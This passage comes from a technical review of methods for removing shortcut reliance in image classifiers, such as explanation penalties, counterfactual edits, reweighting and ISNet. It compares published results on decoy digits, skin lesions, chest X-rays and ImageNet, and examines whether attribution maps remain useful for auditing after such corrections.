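Earlier work often found the concept direction by training a linear classifier to detect the shortcut, but the best detector's direction can be wrong. Suppose one activation is *a*₁ = *s* + *n* and another is *a*₂ = *n*, where *n* is unrelated variation. Adding the shortcut changes only *a*₁, so the true direction is (1, 0). The best detector is *a*₁ − *a*₂, which cancels *n* and has the direction (1, −1). A network that outputs *a*₁ + *a*₂ has no gradient along (1, −1), so its penalty is zero even though it responds fully to the shortcut. The formula for *h* gives the correct direction here because *a*₂ is unrelated to *s*.

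Dreyer and colleagues measured this error by adding the shortcut to images and recording how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the cosine between the estimated direction and the average change was above 0.9 for their formula and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers. Even at a cosine of 0.9, a gradient with no component along *h* can have 44 percent of its length along the true direction, and at 0.6 it can have 80 percent. So RR-ClArC corrected the networks much better with directions from the formula than with those from the classifiers.

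A wrong direction can also overlap with the core feature, and a strong penalty then suppresses the feature that the network should use. Removing the direction outright is even riskier. When P-ClArC removed it from the EfficientNet trained on lesions with hidden bits, accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2 to 19.7 percent. RR-ClArC had mixed results on the real color casts of Camelyon17 in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

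### Using only the hospital's name

Reweighting needs only a shortcut label, such as the hospital's name, and does not require a formula for the stain or a suitable layer. The label also covers more than color. Kömen and colleagues list differences in biopsy technique, tissue preparation, slicing and scanning, and a color transformation does not fully reproduce any of them.

Reweighting still needs every class from every hospital, and RR-ClArC needs at least one class with images from both hospitals. Even very large collections can lack these images. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with tissue from more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*). The code therefore predicts the cancer type perfectly. Unless the developer can merge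 several codes from the same institution, neither reweighting nor RR-ClArC can separate site from cancer type. The developer can still use color jitter and tangent propagation.

Reweighting also doesn't prepare a network for colors that are missing from its training images. In Hua and Zhou's test on unfamiliar stains, Group DRO scored about 1.4 points lower than ordinary training when both used color jitter. That difference is small compared with the variation between laboratories, and Group DRO had little to correct because the classes were already spread evenly.

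## Measured comparisons of explanation penalties and edited inputs

If a shortcut occupies a specific part of an image, researchers can use the same masks to apply an explanation penalty or to edit the input, then compare the results. Heo and colleagues did this with digits, plant leaves, skin lesions and everyday photographs.

### Digits, leaves and lesions

For the digits, they used their half-image decoys. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from leaves with a disease that causes black spots. Earlier work had found that networks used the nutrient solution behind the leaves, so the masks cover the whole background in the plant images. In the lesion images, the masks cover the colored patches. The groups are the ten digits, the two classes of leaf, and three kinds of lesion image (benign with a patch, benign without one, and malignant).

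| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.1 / 28.1 | 74.2 / 58.0 | 66.6 / 58.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Region noise (Avg-Ex) | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
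| Worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds (IBP-Ex) | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

*Each cell gives average group accuracy / worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.*

Region noise helped little on the digits, as the linear example suggests it would for a region of 392 pixels. The gradient penalty and the two worst-case methods did about equally well, and combining the penalty with either worst-case method nearly solved the task.

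The Group DRO result on the digits is probably a copying error. In the training set, each digit always appears in its own color, so Group DRO has no counterexamples to give more weight to and shouldn't be able to raise accuracy from 15.1 to 64.1 percent. The same two accuracies, with the same standard deviations, appear in a list of results for the gradient penalty at a weight of 10, where 64.1 percent is the best result for the penalty alone. The higher figure of 72.5 percent may come from a different weight decay, which Heo and colleagues also tuned for the penalty.

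Heo and colleagues had no test photographs of leaves from outside the laboratory, so they used laboratory photographs and filled the background with one constant color, the average over all training pixels. The fill wouldn't affect a network that used only the leaf, so the test measures reliance on the background. But it may favor noise and worst-case training, because those networks were trained on altered backgrounds and the penalized network was not. Region noise did better here than on the digits. They suspect the background cues are unstable details that even simple perturbations destroy.

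They also tested three networks on images with noise in the background. With the weakest noise, worst-group accuracy was 43.5 percent for ordinary training, 66.1 percent for the gradient penalty and 67.2 percent for the penalty combined with PGD-Ex. With the strongest noise, the figures were 22.0, 34.8 and 50.8 percent, in the same order. The penalty alone was therefore nearly as good as the combination for small changes to the background but not for large ones.

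### Why the combination worked so well on the digits

Heo and colleagues explain the gain with their gradient measurements. Used alone, the penalty left a smaller gradient on the decoy than IBP-Ex did, but IBP-Ex left a smaller decoy gradient relative to the gradient on the digit. Both measures were low when the methods were combined, so the researchers conclude that each method makes up for the other's weakness.

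The measurements support this only loosely. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number doesn't change its predictions, so the relative measure should matter more for accuracy. That measure was five times better for IBP-Ex than for the penalty, yet IBP-Ex was slightly less accurate. Both measures describe small changes to training images, while the test replaces the decoy's color with another digit's.

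The gain held across a range of settings. The combination with PGD-Ex reached between 91.6 and 97.5 percent accuracy with penalty weights from 0.1 to 5, or with limits on the worst-case change from 1 to 5. When either setting was close to zero, accuracy fell to between 58 and 76 percent.

Other penalties also helped in combination, even those that did almost nothing alone. Adding the contextual decomposition penalty to PGD-Ex raised accuracy from 67.6 to 84.8 percent, and adding a penalty on integrated gradients raised it to 80.5 percent. But in a small vision transformer, adding a penalty on attention maps to PGD-Ex left accuracy about the same (63.1 percent, compared with 64.6 percent without it). The combinations are also slow to train. On the lesion images, PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty took seven times as long as ordinary training, and IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty took 3.5 times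 as long.

### Penalties and edited copies on small decoys

Friedrich and colleagues compared five methods based on attributions with one based on edits. They trained a small convolutional network on the original kind of decoy digits and on clothing images with the same gray squares, and a pretrained VGG16 on skin lesion images.

Their edit, a form of counterfactual augmentation, keeps the original training images and adds one copy of each with random values in the marked region.

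| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Edited copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
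| Reward for Grad-CAM on the object | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |

*Test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.*

On the digits, the gradient penalty and the edited copies both brought accuracy back to that of a network trained without decoys. Because both reached this ceiling, the digit results can't be used to tell which method is stronger. On the harder clothing images, the gradient penalty was 1.7 points more accurate than the edited copies. The choice of attribution method made a much larger difference, with accuracy ranging from 76.7 to 89.4 percent across the penalties.

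The methods differed most clearly in how many marked images they needed. Friedrich and colleagues gave each method masks for random subsets of the training images. The gradient penalty needed a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy, while training on edited copies needed considerably more. This fits the linear model, in which penalties tolerate missing masks better than edits do.

The penalty also worked better than edited copies when the masks were incomplete. When the masks covered only half of each square, the penalty raised accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 with full masks. The gain from edited copies fell from 20.0 to 6.7 points. On the clothing images, the penalty's gain fell from 31.1 to 24.2 points, and the gain from edited copies fell from 29.4 to 3.4.

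If an edit changes only half of a square, the other half still reveals the shade, so the edited copy does not contradict the shortcut. A penalty whose mask covers only half of the square also fails in the linear model. But a convolutional network applies the same small filters to masked and unmasked pixels, which may make it hard for the network to respond to one half of the square and ignore the other.

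As a control, Friedrich and colleagues masked a small rectangle that contained neither the square nor the digit. With this mask, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 3.3 points and the edited copies raised it by 0.3, both within the variation between runs. But the contextual decomposition penalty raised it by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct masks (18.2), so most of its benefit didn't come from the information in the masks. Running the same control would help explain why this penalty improved PGD-Ex so much in Heo and colleagues' experiments.

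Training took 96 seconds without a correction, 178 seconds with the edited copies and 492 seconds with the gradient penalty. Both methods could repair a network that had already trained on the decoys for 50 epochs, although the penalty at first caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

### Why the results differ between studies

Friedrich and colleagues reported 98.8 percent accuracy for the gradient penalty on images they call decoy digits. Heo and colleagues reported 72.5 percent on images they call by the same name.

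Much of this gap must come from the difference between the decoys. A square of 16 pixels covers 2 percent of a digit image, whereas Heo and colleagues' decoy covers half and always indicates a wrong digit in the test.

The edits also differ. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the marked pixels in the copies with random values, which removes the original shade. Heo and colleagues added noise to the original color, which a network can average out over hundreds of pixels. The 98.9 percent for edited copies and the 29.5 percent for region noise therefore come from different remedies applied to different shortcuts.

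Differences in networks and measures of success also add to the disagreement. Rieger and colleagues, who introduced the contextual decomposition penalty, found that it outperformed the gradient penalty on skin lesions. Heo and colleagues found no advantage. They point out that Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained VGG network and F1 scores, while they trained a small network from random weights and measured worst-group accuracy.

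### Less disagreement on skin lesions

Heo and colleagues report that most of their methods improved worst-group accuracy on the lesion images, while Friedrich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. The results are closer than they seem. Friedrich and colleagues removed patched images from their test set and measured plain accuracy, so the relevant comparison is with Heo and colleagues' results on unpatched images:

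| Training | Benign, no patch (%) | Malignant (%) | Mean of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Region noise | 62.3 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Mean accuracy hardly changed. The corrected networks recognized more benign lesions but missed more cancers, which is roughly the effect of raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant. With the gradient penalty, the share of cancers missed rose from about 20 to 37 percent. The networks had not become much better at telling benign from malignant lesions, but their errors were more evenly balanced, which improved worst-group accuracy.

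If Friedrich and colleagues' test images have the same proportion of benign cases as the archive, a classifier that labeled every image "benign" would be about 80 percent accurate, so the accuracies of 87 to 88 percent are weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect cancer.

Friedrich and colleagues also made a test set with the same malignant images but only patched benign ones. Accuracy on this set was 93.0 percent for ordinary training, 94.2 percent for the gradient penalty and 92.6 percent for the edited copies. The gap between the two test sets was 4.6 points with ordinary training, and neither remedy narrowed it, although the penalties did lower the attribution on the patches. They take this gap as a sign that the networks still used the patches, but patched lesions may simply be easier to classify.

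Neither study tested the networks on cancers beside a patch, where a successful remedy should help most. Nauta and colleagues ran such a test by pasting patches into malignant images.

### Noise and penalties on ImageNet

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla et al., 2022) tested both approaches on over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, people judged which of a trained network's features belong to the object, and the activation maps of those features served as masks for the core region. For 95 percent of the 5,000 class-feature pairs checked, most workers agreed that the maps showed the same visual attribute across images.

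Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with noise outside the core region, with a penalty on gradients there, or with both. They added noise to only about half of the batches, because networks trained with noise in every batch overfitted to it and became less accurate on clean images. Their penalty uses the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network is confident and correct.

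| Training | Clean images (%) | Noise outside the core (%) | Noise on the core (%) | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 | 62.4 |
| Region noise | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 | 69.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 63.3 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 | 75.9 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. Relative core sensitivity is multiplied by 100.*

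The last column corrects for networks that tolerate noise anywhere in the image. If *C* is the accuracy with noise outside the core, *S* is the accuracy with noise on the core and *ā* is the mean of the two, relative core sensitivity is

(*C* − *S*) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean, so a network that relied only on the core could score 1.

The combination did best, as it did on the decoy digits. But the test adds the same kind of noise that region noise uses in training, which favors that method. A network could learn to tolerate noise in the background and still use the background when it is clean. The penalized networks never trained on noise, so their improvement, though small at 2.4 points, is fairer evidence of reduced reliance on the background.

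Heo and colleagues' fourth dataset consisted of about 600 photographs from this collection, in six classes including gorillas and dragonflies. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these photographs but did not report results for plain region noise.

| Training | Relative core sensitivity | Clean images (%) | Noise on irrelevant regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.9 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
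| Input-gradient penalty | 52.5 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 58.7 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 65.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 |

Noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.9 points and that of the network with the gradient penalty by 6.1 points, but the penalized network was less accurate than the ordinary one with or without noise. With the combination, noise lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Only about 150 of the photographs were test images, so one photograph changes these accuracies by about 0.7 points.

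### Segmenting the image before classifying it

Another edit removes the background from every image, in training and in use. One network segments the image, a program erases everything outside the object, and a second network classifies what is left. In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) compared this pipeline with an explanation penalty they call ISNet.

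ISNet uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as its attribution. This method starts from the score of one class and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it:

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (*z*ₖ ± *ε*)] *R*ₖ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is its weight into unit *k* of the next layer, and *z*ₖ is the total input to unit *k*. The small constant *ε* takes the sign of *z*ₖ and reduces the relevance that passes through units with little input. ISNet is trained with a penalty on background relevance for every class. After training, it uses no masks or LRP, so it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

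Bassi and colleagues added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image to indicate its class. They tested the networks on images with matching shapes, images without shapes, and images with shapes that indicated the wrong class.

| Training | Three dog breeds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 / 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.64 / 0.40 |
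| Input-gradient penalty | 0.85 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
| ISNet | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 |

*Each cell gives F1 scores with matching / no / misleading shapes. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it is averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1.*

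Only the pipeline and ISNet were consistently unaffected by the shapes. The gradient penalty helped on the dogs and faces, but misleading shapes still lowered its score substantially.

A more realistic test used X-rays without added shapes. In large public collections, images of different diseases often come from different hospitals, so a network can identify the hospital instead of the disease. Bassi and colleagues therefore tested the networks on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images.

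| Training | COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | Tuberculosis or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| ISNet | 0.77 | 0.74 |

*Average F1 scores on X-rays from other hospitals.*

On tuberculosis X-rays from the same sources as the training images, ordinary training scored above 0.98 and ISNet scored 0.97, so this test would have made ordinary training look better.

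The pipeline erases everything outside the lungs, but it did worse than ISNet in both tests. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper from the same group, attributes this to new shortcuts in the erased background and the lung borders. A segmented image shows the outline of its mask, much like the filled images that Rong and colleagues studied. The pipeline's classifier also depends on the erasure. When Bassi and colleagues removed the segmenter and gave the classifier whole X-rays, its score on the COVID-19 task fell from 0.65 to 0.22.

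### Where input gradients fail and relevance works

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) compares the penalties on a simple and a difficult task. In the simple task, the position of white pixels in the background of a digit image revealed the digit. When the pixels were misleading, accuracy was 96.7 percent with the gradient penalty, 98.5 percent with ISNet and 12.4 percent with ordinary training. This agrees with Friedrich and colleagues' result on small decoys.

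In the difficult task, a ResNet-50 had to distinguish 120 dog breeds in images where a number printed in the background gave away the breed. The table shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Training | Correct number | No number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Segmentation pipeline | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
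| Dual ISNet | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Here the gradient penalty barely helped. Bassi and colleagues explain that input gradients become noisy in deep networks with large images, and that the network had lowered the penalty by shrinking its gradients overall, without relying more on the dogs. Heo and colleagues saw the same kind of over-smoothing in much smaller networks.

Bassi and colleagues show that, in a network with ReLU units, LRP equals the pixel value times a modified input gradient. The backward pass differs only in multiplying the gradient at each unit by *a*/(*a* + *ε*), where *a* is the unit's output. This suppresses noise from barely active units. With *ε* = 0.01, a unit with an output of 1 passes on 99 percent of the gradient, while one with an output of 0.001 passes on only 9 percent.

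The suppression seems to matter a great deal. A network trained with a similar penalty on the pixel value times the ordinary gradient scored 0.55 on the dog breeds, close to chance, and 0.32 on the COVID-19 X-rays. With a Grad-CAM penalty, the network scored 0.80 despite the printed numbers, but only 0.47 on the X-rays. Bassi and colleagues say that the network had learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that hid its use of the background.

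The original ISNet needs one relevance map per class for every training image, so training it on 120 breeds was estimated to take about two months. Three faster versions trained in about a day. One of them, Dual ISNet, needs only two maps per image. Once trained, an ISNet runs about twice as fast as the pipeline and is a fifth of its size.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ghitu and colleagues report that classifiers trained with their wider penalties, which cover a range of changes to the masked pixels, make 20 percent fewer errors than those trained with the best earlier methods. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on average over their five datasets. They argue that combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty falls short because that penalty does not account for how the gradient changes away from the training image. Their own penalties limit the gradient throughout the range of changes, so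 they need no second term. Matthew Wicker and Vihari Piratla worked on both the new penalties and the combined method, so the study refines their earlier work and is not an independent test.

Other recent studies compare only one of the two methods, explanation penalties or edited inputs, with something else. Delzer and Bender included no penalty on pixel masks, and Alavi compared edited inputs with reweighting but not with explanation penalties.

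### Which differences are large enough to trust

Several differences are much larger than the variation between runs. On the half-image decoys, region noise scored 29.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, far below the gradient penalty even if the penalty's true score was 64.1 percent. The combined methods scored 96.9 percent, far above both. ISNet's lead over the pipeline on COVID-19 X-rays is also clear, since the 95 percent interval for its F1 score runs from 0.755 to 0.791 and the pipeline's from 0.626 to 0.663. The gradient penalty also clearly failed on 120 dog breeds, where its score fell from 0.94 to 0.57 when the printed number was removed.

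On the leaf images, PGD-Ex's worst-group accuracy was ten points higher than the gradient penalty's, a gap many times the variation between runs. But the test used images with constant backgrounds, and nobody knows how well results on such images predict accuracy outside the laboratory.

The lesion results are much less certain. Worst-group accuracy differed by 4.2 points between the gradient penalty and PGD-Ex, which could easily be chance because the standard deviations were 7.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. On ImageNet, region noise gained 7.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over four runs. The 11.8-point gain from combining noise with the penalty is more convincing. On the three dog breeds and the faces, the results for ISNet and the pipeline were too close to show which was better.

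### Whether the comparisons were fair

Heo and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of penalties and edits. They gave both methods the same masks and chose settings by accuracy on validation images. They tried 16 settings for the gradient penalty (four penalty weights, each with four strengths of weight decay) but only five strengths of region noise, so the penalty had the larger search. For the digits, the validation images had misleading decoys like those in the test images, so both methods were tuned on counterexamples that a developer may not have.

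Friedrich and colleagues also marked the same regions for both methods. However, they chose each penalty's weight by its accuracy on the test set, while the edited copies had no weight to tune. This could explain part of the penalty's 1.7-point lead on clothing, although they found that its accuracy was fairly stable over a wide range of weights. Singla and colleagues also gave both methods the same masks, but they wanted to show that the methods were feasible, not to get the best result from each. In the ISNet experiments, the pipeline had extra information because its segmenter also marks the object in every test image.

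Heo, Friedrich, Singla, Bassi and their colleagues tested noise, random pixels and erased backgrounds, but none of them compared the most promising edit with a penalty. That edit fills the masked region with the same region of a randomly chosen image. In the linear example, it removes all the weight on the shortcut, provided that the original images are left out of training.

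## Whether attribution maps still work for auditing after the fix

The comparisons so far were based on results on test images that expose the shortcut. Developers who lack such images often look at an attribution map instead, and if the patch no longer stands out, they conclude that the network has stopped using it. But an explanation penalty trains the network to produce that kind of map, so the map may look this way even if the network still uses the patch. This is one argument for fixing the data rather than using a penalty.

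### The argument for keeping the map out of training

The argument runs as follows:

1. An audit is informative only if networks that still use the shortcut tend to fail it. This requires a measure that training did not push toward a passing score.
2. An explanation penalty pushes the attribution on the masked pixels toward zero, through whatever change in the weights achieves this most easily.
3. A clean map after a penalty is therefore weaker evidence than a clean map after a fix that changed only the data.

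A penalty can make a clean map much weaker evidence that a network ignores the patch. As an invented example, suppose that without a penalty, 90 percent of the networks that ignore the patch have clean maps, and so do 20 percent of the networks that use it. A clean map then multiplies the odds that a network ignores the patch by 90/20 = 4.5, which raises an even chance to 82 percent. If a penalty raises the two shares to 99 and 90 percent, a clean map multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and an even chance becomes 52 percent.

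Training can lower a shortcut's attribution while the network keeps using the shortcut. The pair of ReLU units described earlier has zero slope at every training image but still responds to a whole patch. Bassi and colleagues reported a real case in which a network trained with a Grad-CAM penalty still used the background, but its maps did not show this.

The penalty may also remove the dependence itself. In the linear model, the derivative is the weight on the shortcut, so driving it to zero removes the dependence. If the penalty makes 80 percent of networks ignore the patch, a developer who then sees a clean map can be 81 percent confident that the network ignores it. That is nearly as good as before, but the map adds only one percentage point to the confidence that the training already gave.

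Another reply is that the penalty constrains only the attributions that one method assigns to one set of pixels. Auditors can still use other attribution methods and test the network's behavior.

Data fixes can also optimize the attribution map. Adding weak noise to a region adds nearly the same term to the loss as a penalty on squared gradients, so it optimizes the gradient map even though nobody computes one. The argument for auditing with maps after a data fix is strongest for large edits such as region replacement, which change the map mainly by changing how the network responds to the region.

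### Attribution left on the masked pixels

Friedrich and colleagues compared several penalties with edited copies and measured how much attribution remained on the shortcut. Their "wrong reason" score is the percentage of masked pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold. They discard negative attributions, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and can set the threshold at the average over all test maps. A network can therefore score zero and still respond to the masked pixels, as long as none of their attributions exceeds the threshold.

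They calculated the score with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. Input gradients measure the effect of slight changes to single pixels, while LIME measures the effect of hiding whole segments of the image. Grad-CAM is coarse. In the small network for the digits, each cell in its map probably responds to an area of about 14 by 14 pixels, so a cell over a corner square can also respond to part of the digit.

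| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| Edited copies | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
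| Influence-function penalty | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 15.9 / 39.1 / 40.2 | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the object | 11.9 / 46.8 / 53.8 | 29.4 / 27.8 / 51.4 | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |

*Each cell gives the wrong-reason score in percent by input gradient / Grad-CAM / LIME.*

On the digits, the input-gradient penalty reduced the input-gradient measure from 23.1 to 0.0 percent, but left 13.3 percent by Grad-CAM and 32.1 percent by LIME. Edited copies left 7.3 percent by input gradients, 14.7 percent by Grad-CAM and 36.9 percent by LIME. Input gradients exaggerated the penalty's advantage, since the two remedies were nearly equal by the other two methods and in accuracy. However, the Grad-CAM and LIME measures also fell under the penalty, which suggests that it did reduce the network's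 reliance on the squares.

It is hard to say how much reliance remained, because Friedrich and colleagues list no scores for a network trained without squares, and LIME might score such a network well above zero too.

The results on the clothing images are a clearer warning about auditing with attribution maps. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty had the lowest Grad-CAM score, 4.6 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the network trained with the input-gradient penalty. But its accuracy was only 78.6 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the input-gradient network. Input gradients wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because its score on that measure, 2.1 percent, was the second lowest. Grad-CAM also relies on gradients, so the two measures may have improved together.

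LIME, which none of the penalties used, did much better on the clothing. It ranked the networks in order of accuracy, except for the bottom two, whose accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. This is encouraging for audits that use a different attribution method from the one used in the penalty, though seven kinds of training on one dataset are a small sample.

On the skin lesions, the edited copies barely changed any of the scores, so their maps still indicated that the network might be using the patches. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 percent, but the accuracy gap between the test sets with patched and unpatched benign lesions (which may have other causes) narrowed only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. Friedrich and colleagues count lower scores as a benefit of the penalties even when accuracy doesn't improve. According to the argument against penalties, networks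 that still use the patches would also have lower scores without better accuracy.

Attribution maps can still be useful outside the mask, where the penalty does not act. After penalizing attribution on the patches, Friedrich and colleagues saw in the maps that the network responded to the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut they had not known about.

### Better maps without better predictions

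A map may be a poor audit even if training never optimized it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected networks that generalize well to have maps that match expert knowledge. They marked the relevant region of each image, treated everything outside it as irrelevant, and compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

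- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the region during training, but tests the network on whole images.
- ActDiff is a consistency loss that penalizes the distance between a network's internal activations for the whole image and for the shuffled version.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell those two sets of activations apart, and trains the classifier to make this impossible.
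- GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the region.
- The last alternative is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

In a synthetic task, a ResNet-18 had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct class in all 500 training images and the opposite class in the validation and test images. With ordinary training, the network learned to rely on the box, so its area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell to about 0, meaning it ranked the classes backward.

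Networks learned to count crosses with masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training, although adversarial training was harder to get working. The two gradient penalties stopped networks from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best performance. All methods except ordinary and masked training moved the attribution off the box. Across all runs, networks with better maps tended to generalize better.

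Masked training was the exception. It generalized well, but the attribution stayed on the box. The network never trained on images with an intact box, so it was never taught to ignore one. The box may have shifted every image's score by a similar amount, whichever corner it was in. This would produce a strong attribution without changing the ranking of the images.

The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. The first was to recognize an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90 percent of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90 percent came from the other. The relevant region was a large circle that left out the edges of the image, where the collections differed visibly. The second task was to recognize pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray, and the relevant region was the area inside boxes that experts had drawn around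 the disease.

Viviano and colleagues scored each map by selecting its strongest pixels, as many as the relevant region contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the region by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect map scores 1. A random map would score about 0.33 if the region covered half the image, but much lower if the region were a small box, so scores are not comparable between tasks.

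| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
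| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

*Results with the shortcut reversed in testing, averaged over ten runs. Overlap is by input gradient / integrated gradients / occlusion, which blanks one square of the image at a time.*

On the heart images, the three methods with the highest AUC also had the highest overlap by integrated gradients. This did not hold for pneumonia, where ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result, but lowered the overlap on all three measures. GradMask had the best overlap by input gradient, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. It may have stopped using the direction of the X-ray without learning to recognize pneumonia.

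Viviano and colleagues also trained and tested the networks on X-rays in which the shortcut did not predict the disease:

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Masked training | 0.90 | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.21 / 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.06 |
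| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.26 / 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.09 / 0.04 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.93 | 0.46 / 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.10 / 0.12 |

When there was no shortcut to remove, several remedies made the classifier worse. ActDiff's AUC on the heart images was low because the penalty was too strong. A wider search over penalty weights restored the AUC to 0.93, but the same search did not help on pneumonia.

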